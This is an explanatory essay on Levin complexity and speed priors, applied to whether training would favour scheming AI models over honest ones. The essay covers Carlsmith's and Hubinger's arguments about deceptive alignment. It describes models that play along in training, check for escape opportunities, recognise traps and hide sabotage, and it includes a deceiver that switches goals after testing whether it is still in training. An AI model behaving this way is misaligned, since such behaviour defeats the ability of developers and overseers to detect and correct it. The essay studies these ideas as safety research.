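# The exchange rate between program length and running time in Levin-style complexity

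## Programs as hypotheses, and the two costs at issue

Levin complexity is a measure from theoretical computer science that combines a program's length and running time into a single score. Every measure of this kind needs an exchange rate, which sets how much extra running time one bit of saved length can offset. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI became interested in this rate because of a worry about training, where a program that behaves well only to serve a hidden purpose may be shorter than a sincere program but also slower.

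Two programs can print exactly the same output even though one is 50 bits shorter and the other runs slightly faster. The output then gives no reason to prefer either program, so choosing between them requires a rule that either assigns speed a value in bits or ignores it.

### Length as a prior

The rule that ignores speed came first, and the others build on it. It is based on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine has an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. That description is a program. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a universal machine to an ordinary computer whose memory can grow as required.

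Everything observed so far can be written as a string of digits. A program that prints this string and then keeps printing amounts to a hypothesis about where the string came from, and its further output is a prediction. For example, if the string is one thousand 9s, one program could loop, printing 9 forever, and another could store all thousand 9s and print a 4 after them. Both fit the evidence, but they predict different values for digit 1,001. Almost everyone would prefer the loop, and one reason is that it takes a few dozen characters to write, while the other program takes more than a thousand.

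The description length of a program $p$, written $|p|$, is the number of bits in it on a fixed reference machine (a different machine would give a different number). The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity, while a typical random thousand-digit number has high complexity because no program for it is much shorter than the number itself. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, the phrase "a random thousand digit number" is short but doesn't count as a description, since it fits many numbers.

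The step from length to probability came from Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, who assigned prior probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce them. Leonid Levin, after whom the time-charging measure is named, later made the scheme rigorous. In the form that *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives, the prior probability of seeing a string that begins with $x$ is

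$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $U$ is the universal machine and the asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. Every program whose output begins with $x$ contributes a weight of $2^{-|p|}$. To predict the next bit, divide $M$ of the extended string by $M$ of the string so far.

Why that weight and not some other? Rathmanner and Hutter derive it from a refusal to take sides. Assume that some program of at most $\ell$ bits generates the world, and give each of the $2^{\ell}$ strings of exactly $\ell$ bits the same probability, $2^{-\ell}$. A program shorter than $\ell$ bits can fill the leftover space with any padding at all and still do the same thing. There are $2^{\ell-|p|}$ ways to pad program $p$, so its total share is

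$$2^{\ell-|p|} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-|p|}$$

and $\ell$ has dropped out. The same number is the chance of writing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Short programs come out ahead although nobody put a preference for them into the assumptions, and Rathmanner and Hutter see in this a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is less convinced and finds it unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes. Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to converge on every computable pattern because it gives some positive weight to every hypothesis in its class. One can describe the same family of predictors using starting distributions other than the fair coin, and the neat link between weight and description length then disappears. The halving of weight with each extra bit thus follows from assuming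 a fair coin.

### What 50 bits are worth

Grant the assumption, and differences in length become betting odds. If program $a$ is $k$ bits shorter than program $b$, the prior odds of $a$ over $b$ are

$$\frac{2^{-|a|}}{2^{-|b|}} = 2^{|b|-|a|} = 2^{k}$$

One bit gives odds of 2 to 1, and ten bits give 1,024 to 1. Fifty bits of code would fit in seven characters of text, yet they give odds of about 1.1 quadrillion to 1.

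Evidence then multiplies the odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, that is, the probability that $a$ gave to the data divided by the probability that $b$ gave to it. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log_2(\text{posterior odds}) = k + \log_2 \frac{P(\text{data}\mid a)}{P(\text{data}\mid b)}$$

Evidence can also be measured in bits. If $b$ assigned an observation twice the probability that $a$ did, that observation reduces $a$'s lead by one bit, and fifty such observations cancel a 50-bit lead. A single wrong prediction eliminates a program that makes definite predictions, whatever its length.

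Sterkenburg sets out a result that relates a program's length to prediction error. Suppose a forecaster averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its current odds, and incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 q$ after every observation, where $q$ is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The forecaster's total penalty exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is the hypothesis's starting weight, because the forecaster gives the whole sequence at least $w$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. If $w = 2^{-|p|}$, this bound is $|p|$. Fifty extra bits of program therefore raise the bound by 50 bits in total, however long the sequence runs.

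The two programs in the puzzle have identical outputs, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and no amount of data changes the initial odds. Solomonoff's rule therefore favors the shorter program at a quadrillion to one. It would do so even if that program needed longer than the age of the universe to run, because running time appears nowhere in $M$. The lack of a time limit also helps make $M$ impossible to compute exactly, because a program that has printed nothing for a million years might still print $x$ tomorrow, and no general procedure can tell whether it will. Counting slowness against a hypothesis therefore requires changing the rule.

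### The strategic program and the honest one

In the theory of scheming, programs stand for the algorithms that a trained neural network might implement. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that understands how its developers are training it and seeks high reward in training specifically so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. Such an AI must know that it is in training, have a goal that extends past the training episode, and judge that behaving well now will serve that goal. Here, a *strategic program* is a hypothesis or model that behaves well in training only because it reasons that doing so serves some other goal.

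An *honest program*, which Carlsmith calls a "training saint", pursues the trained-for task directly, with no such reasoning. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the honest program has gold coins as its goal, while the strategic program might have any goal and collects coins to get through training. Honesty here describes how a program gets from its goal to its actions. It doesn't guarantee safety, since developers can train for a bad goal. Other possibilities include a model that cares about reward for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such a model is plausible because it combines a simple goal with no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, so both costs matter in that comparison too.

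The same puzzle arises with a good enough schemer. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub (2022), stresses in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a model pretending to do the right thing behaves the same during training as one that is really trying to. The likelihood ratio is again 1, so the choice depends on the prior. Here the prior is the inductive bias of training, the tendency of gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps) to settle on some algorithms rather than others that perform equally well.

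How closely this bias resembles Solomonoff's is an open question. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm, and speed by the amount of computation the algorithm uses. Carlsmith is wary of imagining the algorithm rewritten in an arbitrary programming language, and would rather count the parameters the network uses to implement it. He also warns against calling a hypothesis "simple" merely because it has a high prior probability. The connection between simplicity and prior probability would have to be shown for neural networks, whereas Solomonoff's scheme builds it in by making a program that is 50 bits shorter than another $2^{50}$ times as probable a priori.

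People in the field still reason in bits. A reader asked Hubinger how the chance of deception would change under two or four times as much optimisation pressure against it. He replied that these factors correspond to only one or two bits, and that for almost any training setup he would be surprised by a gap that small between deceptive and non-deceptive models.

### Shorter but slower

The argument for expecting a strategic program is that it can be shorter than an honest one. Many goals that reach far enough into the future give a program a reason to do well in training, because a program that survives training can pursue its goal later. The honest program's goal has to be the task itself. A process that favours short programs can therefore select a scheming goal that takes very little code to specify, which makes the strategic program shorter if the task is complicated.

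The argument against the strategic program is that it takes longer to run. It has to work out that cooperating serves its goal, and it has to keep checking for an opportunity to escape or take over. If it does anything covert in the meantime, it must also hide it. The honest program skips these steps and just does the task.

Carlsmith compares the last burden to that of a murderer who has to invent an account of the evening and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect can just remember what happened. But a schemer can avoid this burden by doing nothing covert until its chance comes. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* uses the time argument to raise the hope that a strong enough penalty on slow programs might "squeeze out" the extra thinking that deception needs. It also gives the rebuttal that, with varied enough tasks and large enough models, pressures for simplicity and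 speed may both favour programs that learn as they run.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives short pseudocode for an honest program and a strategic one, both of which call the same search routine. The honest program loads a stored stand-in for the training objective and searches for the action that scores best on it. The strategic program loads the simplest objective available and searches over the training environment and the outside world together. During that search, it has to work out that it must pass training and what training rewards.

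The post also sketches a faster deceiver, which stores both the training objective and its own, and switches between them after testing whether it is still in training. One possible test is to look for the factors of RSA-2048, a large number chosen to be hard to factor. This program is slightly longer than the honest one, because it contains an extra objective and a test, and slightly slower, because it has to run the test. It therefore ranks below the honest program at any exchange rate. The exchange rate matters only when one program is shorter and the other is faster, as with the simple strategic program and the honest one.

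Even there, it may be too simple to say that the strategic model is shorter but slower. Hubinger treats a model as a stock of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an objective, and assumes that the first two take the same amount of code in every kind of model. The strategic model then works out what its trainers want each time it runs, so the answer takes computation but no space in the weights. Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, objected that to play along, the strategic model must already have the training objective in its world knowledge, along with a pointer that picks it out. An honest model could use the same pointer as its goal, which would remove most of the saving in length. Carlsmith suggests that the scheming itself may also need machinery stored in the weights, in which case the strategic program's reasoning would add to its length as well as its running time.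 On rough estimates, he suspects that the added time is the larger disadvantage.

Length and running time can't be compared directly, however, because length is measured in bits and running time in steps. If one program is 50 bits shorter than another but takes a million more steps, we can't say which is better until we fix how many bits a step, or a doubling of steps, is worth. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* calls this quantity the "exchange rate" and leaves its value open. Levin's measure sets it at one bit for each doubling of the running time. Whether the strategic program or the honest one ranks higher can depend on this rate.

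## Levin's measure and what one bit buys

Write $t(p,x)$ for the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print the string $x$ on the reference machine, and treat it as infinite if $p$ never prints $x$. The Levin complexity of $x$ is

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) call the expression in braces a program's Kt-cost. $Kt(x)$ is the lowest Kt-cost of any program for $x$. A 30-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt-cost of 30 + 10 = 40 bits. If it ran for 2,048 steps, its Kt-cost would be 41 bits, the same as that of a 31-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps.

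Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate the measure with prime numbers. Writing out a 1,000-bit prime takes about 1,000 bits of code. A much shorter program could compute a prime of that size, since it needs only the number 1,000 and a fixed method. But the fastest deterministic method they cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for an $n$-bit prime, or $2^{500}$ here, which adds about 500 bits to the score. At least one 1,000-bit prime therefore has a Kt of at most about 500, plus the small length of the program. Kolmogorov complexity leaves out the 500 bits for running time because it counts only the length of the code.

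### Origins

Levin published the search procedure behind this measure before the measure itself. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), a two-page paper that the journal received in June 1972, covers problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as finding a short proof. Levin states without proof that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small additive term. The paper doesn't include the formula for Kt.

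Levin and the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov disagreed about which of the paper's results was worth publishing. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov thought the optimal algorithm too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov preferred Levin's other result, that any such problem can be translated into one of a few "universal" ones (now called NP-completeness). Levin thought the universal problems he had found were of narrow interest. Kolmogorov agreed to support submitting the algorithm on condition that Levin also include the universality result.

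In *A Concept of Independence with Applications in Various Fields of Mathematics* (1980), Levin gave the formula with a base-2 logarithm. The paper usually cited is his *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), which uses natural logarithms. It also measures program length in natural units, so one bit and one doubling of the running time each count as about 0.69, and one bit still offsets one doubling. The units have to match, because adding a natural logarithm to a length in bits would let each bit offset a slowdown by a factor of about 2.72 instead of 2.

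### The break-even ratio

Suppose programs $a$ and $b$ print the same string, and $a$ is $k$ bits shorter. Program $a$ has the better score when

$$|a| + \log_2 t(a) < |b| + \log_2 t(b)$$

Moving the lengths to one side and the times to the other gives

$$\log_2 \frac{t(a)}{t(b)} < |b| - |a| = k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{t(a)}{t(b)} < 2^{k}$$

A program that is $k$ bits shorter than another has the better score if it takes less than $2^k$ times as long to run. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues state the same rule for ties in *Frontier Search*. If two programs have equal scores and one is $m$ bits shorter, the shorter one runs $2^m$ times as long.

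| Bits saved ($k$) | Break-even ratio ($2^k$) | Break-even time for the shorter program if the longer one takes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

The last entry is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is fewer than thirteen characters of text. Levin's measure counts running time, but gives it very little weight compared with program length.

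Only the ratio of the two running times matters. Measuring time in microseconds instead of seconds adds about 20 bits to every program's score and doesn't change the ranking.

### The price of one more step

Because the rule prices doublings, the price of a single step depends on how long the program already runs. Differentiating the time term gives the price at the margin:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log_2 t = \frac{1}{t \ln 2} \approx \frac{1.44}{t} \text{ bits per step}$$

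One extra step adds about 0.0014 bits to Levin's measure for a program that takes 1,000 steps, and about 1.4 billionths of a bit for one that takes a billion. Doubling the running time adds one bit, whether from one step to two or from one million steps to two million.

How much a million extra steps adds to Levin's measure therefore depends on how long the program already runs. They add $\log_2 1{,}001$, or just under 10 bits, to a 1,000-step program, but only about 0.0014 bits to a billion-step program. The most they can add is just under 20 bits, when the program would otherwise finish in a single step. A program that is 50 bits shorter than its rival but takes a million more steps therefore scores lower on Levin's measure, whatever the rival's running time. Similarly, a fixed amount of strategic reasoning adds less to the measure when a program's ordinary task already takes a lot of computation.

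### Where the logarithm comes from

Why take the logarithm of the time, rather than charge for the steps themselves? The answer comes from Levin's search.

Levin's search looks for a program that prints $x$ by running candidates in phases, with more time for shorter programs. Each run has a time limit, so a program that never halts can't block the others. In phase $i$, the search runs each program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps. In phase 3, a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program gets two, and a three-bit program gets one. Phase 4 restarts these programs with twice the time and runs each four-bit program for one step.

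A program finishes in phase $i$ if its allowance covers its running time. As Filan and colleagues show, this condition can be rearranged into Levin's score:

$$t(p) \le 2^{i-|p|} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |p| + \log_2 t(p) \le i$$

The number of the first phase in which $p$ finishes is therefore the Kt-cost of $p$, rounded up to a whole number. The logarithm appears because allowances double with each phase, so the phase number counts doublings.

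A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 10-bit program that needs 1,024,000 both score 29.97 bits under Levin's measure, because the second is 10 bits shorter but takes 1,024 times as many steps. In phase 29 of Levin search, the 20-bit program gets 512 steps and the 10-bit program gets 524,288, so neither finishes. In phase 30 they get 1,024 and 1,048,576 steps, and both finish.

How much work has the search done by then? If every string of bits counts as a program, there are $2^{\ell}$ programs of length $\ell$, and each gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps in phase $i$. Each length then uses $2^i$ steps, and the $i$ different lengths use $i \times 2^i$. Adding up the first thirty phases gives

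$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} i\,2^i = 29 \times 2^{31} + 2 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{10} \text{ steps}$$

The total is lower if programs are self-delimiting, as in Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. Such programs mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of a longer one. Their weights $2^{-|p|}$ add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps and all thirty phases together take fewer than $2^{31}$, about 2.1 billion.

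The base-2 logarithms of these two totals are 35.9 and 31, and the Kt-cost is 29.97, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the effort needed to find the program by blind search. The search runs about $2^{|p|}$ steps in total for each step of $p$, so finding $p$ takes about $2^{|p|} \times t(p)$ steps. Length is already logarithmic, since each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and taking the logarithm of this product puts time on the same scale.

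The search also makes Kt computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Running the phases until some program prints $x$ gives $Kt(x)$, rounded up to a whole bit. If a program hasn't printed $x$ by the end of phase $i$, its length plus the log of its running time is above $i$, even if it would print $x$ later. The rounding hides differences of less than a bit between programs that finish in the same phase.

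In the 1980 report, Levin showed that an algorithm can list all the strings with $Kt = n$ in time $2^n$, and that Kt is, up to a constant factor, the smallest function for which this is possible. This limits how much a better search could reduce the penalty for program length. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) examines how much slower universal search is than the best program for a task. The slowdown grows exponentially with that program's length. Making it grow only polynomially would require P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly. Whether P = NP is unknown.

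Guessing bits at random doesn't help either. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider a search for an $n$-bit string that only brute force can find. A machine could guess the first $k$ bits and search through the rest, which shortens each run to $2^{n-k}$ steps, but the guess is right only once in $2^k$ tries. Time divided by the probability of success, which they call "proper time", therefore stays at $2^n$ for every $k$. If a program is chosen by tossing a coin for each of its bits, the chance of getting $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$. Its running time divided by that chance is $2^{|p|} \times t(p)$, and the logarithm of this is its Kt-cost.

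### Easy to find is not the same as true

This derivation gives Levin's rate a clear meaning, but only for search. Levin had in mind problems whose solutions can be checked. If two programs both print the factors of a large number, multiplying the factors confirms the answer. Neither program is more correct than the other, so the only remaining question is how long it takes to find a solution.

Achille and Soatto distinguish this kind of problem from inductive inference, where a learner tries to predict what comes next from past data. When answers can be checked, brute-force search eventually finds the right one, so experience can only save time. They prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speedup equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Ten bits of relevant information can therefore make the solver about a thousand times faster.

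When choosing between hypotheses, we want to know which program produced the data. Suppose two programs fit everything seen so far, but a blind search would take a thousand times longer to find one than the other. This difference in search time is evidence about which one produced the data only if we assume that the source was also more likely to use programs that are quick to find. The assumption might hold for a trained network, because training is itself a search, but gradient descent adjusts weights and doesn't run through programs in order of length.

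Schmidhuber, whose speed prior builds on the same search, explicitly adds the assumption that the total prior probability of everything the fastest enumeration can't compute within time $t$ should be inversely proportional to $t$. He finds this natural from a "resource-oriented point of view", but the optimality of the search doesn't imply it.

Even within the search, the length term reflects a prior. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a general version that gives program $p$ up to $2^i P(p)$ steps in phase $i$, where $P$ is any probability distribution over programs. A program's score is then $-\log_2 P(p) + \log_2 t(p)$. Levin's formula follows when $P(p) = 2^{-|p|}$, the coin-tossing weight that Solomonoff's scheme also uses. If earlier experience suggests that certain long programs are promising, giving them more weight lets the search find them sooner. The time term stays the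 same, since a program that runs twice as long takes twice the work to test.

### The matching prior

Anyone willing to make the extra assumption can turn Kt-cost into a probability in the way Solomonoff did with length. Filan and colleagues define

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t(p,x))} = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $p \to x$ means that $p$ prints a string beginning with $x$. This is Solomonoff's sum with each program's weight divided by its running time. The 20-bit and 10-bit programs from the search example each contribute about $9.5 \times 10^{-10}$. $Kt$ uses only the best program for $x$, while $S_{Kt}$ adds up the contributions of all of them, so many mediocre programs can together outweigh one good one.

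If one program is $k$ bits shorter than another and takes $r$ times as long, dividing by running time makes the odds in its favour $2^k / r$ to 1. A fifty-bit advantage gives odds of 1.1 quadrillion to one when running time is ignored. If the shorter program is a million times slower, the odds are still 1.1 billion to one, and they become even when $r$ reaches $2^{50}$.

Filan and colleagues show that the prior does limit the total probability of strings that are slow to compute. Strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total probability of at most $1/t$, so those that need more than a million steps have a total probability of at most one millionth.

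Unlike Solomonoff's weights, these weights change as the data grow, because $t(p,x)$ is the time taken to print everything seen so far. Suppose one program prints $n$ symbols in $n$ steps and another, 20 bits shorter, takes $n^2$ steps. The shorter program is $n$ times slower, so its 20-bit advantage falls to 10 bits after 1,024 symbols and to zero after $2^{20}$, about a million. Filan and colleagues prove more generally that if some program prints the sequence within a given time bound, the share of the prior assigned to programs whose running time grows faster than that bound shrinks to zero. A program that is always 1,000 times slower than another has a fixed penalty of about 10 bits relative to it, however long the sequence becomes.

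## The runtime a scheming model could afford

Applying the break-even ratio to scheming requires estimating how many bits a strategic program saves and how much longer it runs. Carlsmith roughly estimated both in 2023 and concluded that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. At Levin's rate, the same estimates imply the opposite by an enormous margin.

### Two estimates of the saving in length

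Carlsmith measures length in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. His first estimate caps what a model could save by not representing a complicated goal such as honesty. He takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most

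$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{6} \text{ parameters}$$

If the simplest goal that leads to scheming took one parameter, a strategic model would save 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the total.

Even this is probably far too much, because a schemer has to know what honesty is to pretend to be honest. Honest and scheming models therefore both store the concept in their world model, the part of the network that represents how things are. The scheming model saves length only if the pointer to its goal is shorter than the honest model's pointer to honesty.

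To estimate that saving, Carlsmith imagines a world model with $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion. Each concept can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient labelling needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the honest goal has a label of average length and each bit takes one parameter, the strategic model saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

### Ten steps in ten thousand

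To estimate the added running time, Carlsmith considers a network with 1,000 layers that handles each input in a single pass of fewer than 10,000 serial steps, which have to happen one after another. A strategic model has to reason from "I want this later" to "I should do well in training now". He assumes that this takes at least ten steps and that the model finishes it before starting on its task. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the computation.

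Scheming therefore saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters and uses up 0.1% of the compute. Carlsmith finds it strange to expect, without further argument, that the saving would outweigh the extra compute. If the saving is only 50 parameters, or 0.000000005%, the gap is even larger. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and invites readers who know more about network architectures to attempt a better one.

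### The same figures at Levin's rate

Keep the allowance of one bit per parameter, and let the strategic program take 10,000 steps where the honest one takes 9,990. The extra running time then adds

$$\log_2 \frac{10{,}000}{9{,}990} \approx \log_2 1.001 \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}$$

to the strategic program's Kt-cost, while its shorter pointer takes off up to 50 bits. The strategic program wins by 49.9986 bits. Its break-even ratio is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, so it would still have the better score if it needed ten quintillion steps for each input instead of ten thousand. The larger saving of a million bits would cover a slowdown of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, a number with 301,030 digits.

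The saving could be far smaller than 50 bits. Anything above 0.0014 bits is enough to offset the ten steps, and one bit would let the strategic program spend half of its running time on scheming.

### What percent for percent assumes

The two verdicts differ because the two methods put very different prices on running time. Carlsmith doesn't state a scoring rule, but comparing a percentage of parameters with a percentage of compute amounts to ranking programs by length multiplied by running time. For a program of $N$ bits that takes $T$ steps, the logarithm of that product is $\ln N + \ln T$, and a small change in either quantity changes it by

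$$\frac{dN}{N} + \frac{dT}{T}$$

A 1% cut in length exactly offsets a 1% increase in running time. To express this in bits, multiply through by $N$ and set the result beside the change in Levin's score:

$$\text{percent for percent: } \; dN + N\,\frac{dT}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Levin: } \; dN + \frac{1}{\ln 2}\,\frac{dT}{T}$$

Both expressions charge for the proportional increase in running time, $dT/T$. The first charges $N$ bits per unit of it and the second charges $1/\ln 2$, about 1.44 bits. Dividing one by the other gives

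$$\frac{N}{1/\ln 2} = N \ln 2 \approx 7 \times 10^{11} \quad \text{for } N = 10^{12}$$

For a trillion-bit model, then, the percent-for-percent rule prices running time about 700 billion times higher than Levin's measure does. In a score of the form $|p| + \alpha \log_2 t(p)$, where $\alpha$ is the time coefficient, Levin sets $\alpha$ to 1 and Carlsmith's comparison sets it to about 700 billion. An extra 0.1% of running time then costs a billion bits, which neither 50 bits nor a million can cover. (If each parameter took 16 bits instead of one, the factor would be 16 times larger and the percentages would stay the same.)

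The gap grows with the size of the model because Levin's measure counts saved bits in absolute terms. Saving fifty bits offsets the same factor of extra running time in a 100-bit program as in a trillion-bit one. The percentage rule instead counts those bits as a fraction of the program's length, which is half for the first program and negligible for the second.

Carlsmith's conclusion would hold even if one percent of the parameters mattered much more than one percent of the compute. A saving of a million parameters would balance the ten steps only if one percent of the parameters mattered 1,000 times as much as one percent of the compute. For a saving of 50 parameters, the ratio would have to be 20 million. Levin's rate is 700 billion, far above both.

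Which exchange rate makes sense depends on why training would favour short or fast programs at all. Carlsmith separates two possible reasons. A network might earn more reward by using spare parameters and steps for the task, or gradient descent might prefer simple or fast algorithms regardless of reward. If the first reason is right, it's hard to see how freeing 50 parameters in a trillion could matter. If the second is right, he grants that gradient descent might favour simplicity strongly enough for such a small saving to matter, but asks why anyone should think so.

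Levin's rate, read as a prior, is a precise version of this second possibility. Its derivation applies to blind search, not gradient descent, but the percentage rule has no derivation even for blind search. Nobody has shown that a percent of a network's parameters and a percent of its steps contribute similar amounts to its reward.

### Would scheming take only ten steps?

Ten steps may be too few, and the total of 10,000 also needs checking. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count the steps in the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a language model can carry out without producing readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they find upper limits ranging from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper limit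 of 21,235 for a newer Gemma 4 model, based on an automated count. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use slightly different rules for what one step may do and find that no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

So 10,000 steps is about right for current models, although not for one with 1,000 layers. Sheffield and colleagues approximate the depth of a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, as

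$$L \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width of each layer and $S$ is the length of the text. For a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), this comes to 90 steps per layer. A network with 120 layers, the number Carlsmith mentions as a rumour about GPT-4, would take 10,800 steps, and one with 1,000 layers would take 90,000.

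These steps are very small, though. Adding 16,384 numbers in pairs takes 14 of them, so ten could hardly be enough to reason about training and power. If each step of reasoning instead takes a whole layer, ten steps use 10 of the 120 layers, or 8.3% of the pass. This makes the argument against scheming from percentage of runtime 83 times stronger. At Levin's rate, the penalty rises to 0.13 bits.

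Deciding to play along is also the part of scheming that takes the least computation. The model also has to check for chances to escape, while developers may be setting traps. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into crimes and control much of what they hear. A model that checks too little may get caught or wait too long, but too much checking leaves less capacity for its task, which training penalizes.

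Active sabotage takes still more computation, because the model also has to hide it. Carlsmith expects such overhead to be substantial for models only somewhat better than humans. People who worry most about scheming tend to expect little overhead, and he thinks they are picturing a model far more capable than its overseers.

None of this makes much difference at Levin's rate. The table shows how much shorter a strategic program must be than an honest program of a trillion bits for the two to have equal Levin complexity.

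| Running time compared with the honest program | Saving needed at Levin's rate | Saving needed percent for percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 times (ten steps of 10,000) | 0.0014 bits | 1 billion bits |
| 1.09 times (ten layers of 120) | 0.13 bits | 83 billion bits |
| 2 times | 1 bit | 500 billion bits |
| 100 times | 6.6 bits | 990 billion bits |
| 1,000 times | 10 bits | 999 billion bits |

A model that spent 99% of its time watching for a chance to escape would give up 6.6 bits of a 50-bit lead.

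*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that training or the developers may remove schemers that can't reliably tell a trap from a real opportunity, and other models then take their place. Sabotage can also reduce reward directly. In both cases the strategic program no longer produces the same output as the honest one, so the evidence counts against it and can cancel a 50-bit lead, however little time the scheming took.

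Schemers might be able to reduce the extra running time. The same post suggests that they could rely on quick habits suited to each kind of task, as other models do, and reason about their goals only when it matters. Carlsmith adds that a network might do its strategic reasoning in parallel with its work, or remember the conclusion instead of rederiving it for every input.

The extra running time for scheming is also a smaller share of a longer computation. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write out more reasoning. Suppose a model makes 1,000 passes of 10,000 steps each for one task and has to reason about scheming only once. Ten steps are then a millionth of the total, the same share as a million parameters in a trillion, so Carlsmith's first comparison becomes a tie. For the 50-parameter saving to tie, the task would have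 to take 200 billion steps. His percentages therefore favour the honest program less clearly for models that reason at length than for the single-pass network he considered.

### Does scheming need code of its own?

Running time adds little to complexity at Levin's rate, so whether that rate favors the strategic program depends on whether the program is really shorter. The figures so far follow Hubinger's assumption that only the goals differ in length. But Carlsmith suggests that scheming may also need its own machinery in the weights, which would reduce the saving in length.

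If the strategic program's goal is $k$ bits shorter, its extra machinery takes $m$ bits and it runs $r$ times as long, it has the better Levin score only when

$$k - m > \log_2 r$$

With $k = 50$ and $r = 1.001$, the advantage disappears once the machinery takes 50 bits. With 60 bits of machinery, the honest program is ahead by 10 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favor.

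Fifty bits is very little room for a procedure for deciding to play along, looking for opportunities and recognising traps. *The behavioral selection model* notes that simplicity arguments usually count only the goal, not the other weights involved in pursuing it. Its example is circuitry that stops a model from pursuing reward in certain circumstances. If those circumstances never arise in training, a model without the circuitry would be simpler and perform just as well.

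*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates that making a language model "try hard and exploit existing knowledge" takes at most a few kilobytes of information. One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, or 160 times the saving from the pointer. This rough estimate is an upper bound and isn't specific to scheming, but if a disposition to scheme took even a hundredth of a kilobyte more than a disposition to do the task, the difference would cancel the saving.

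However, Hubinger's assumption has some merit, because a capable model may already have a general planner that can find the steps towards any goal it receives. Given a long-term goal, such a planner would work out the value of playing along without any code specific to scheming, and $m$ would be close to zero. Carlsmith's doubts are strongest for networks whose goals are a jumble of habits and heuristics, with no separate planner that can pursue whatever goal training puts in.

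This leaves the Levin verdict much less secure than a margin of 49.9986 bits suggests. The margin is the difference between two lengths that nobody has measured. In a model with a trillion parameters, an error of a few dozen bits in $m$ could reverse the result.

### Is one pointer shorter than another?

The saving of 50 bits is itself doubtful. Carlsmith questions whether a pointer to a complicated concept needs to be longer than a pointer to a simple one. "Wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may take more parameters to represent than "pleasure". But once a model has learned both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes more parameters than pursuing the other.

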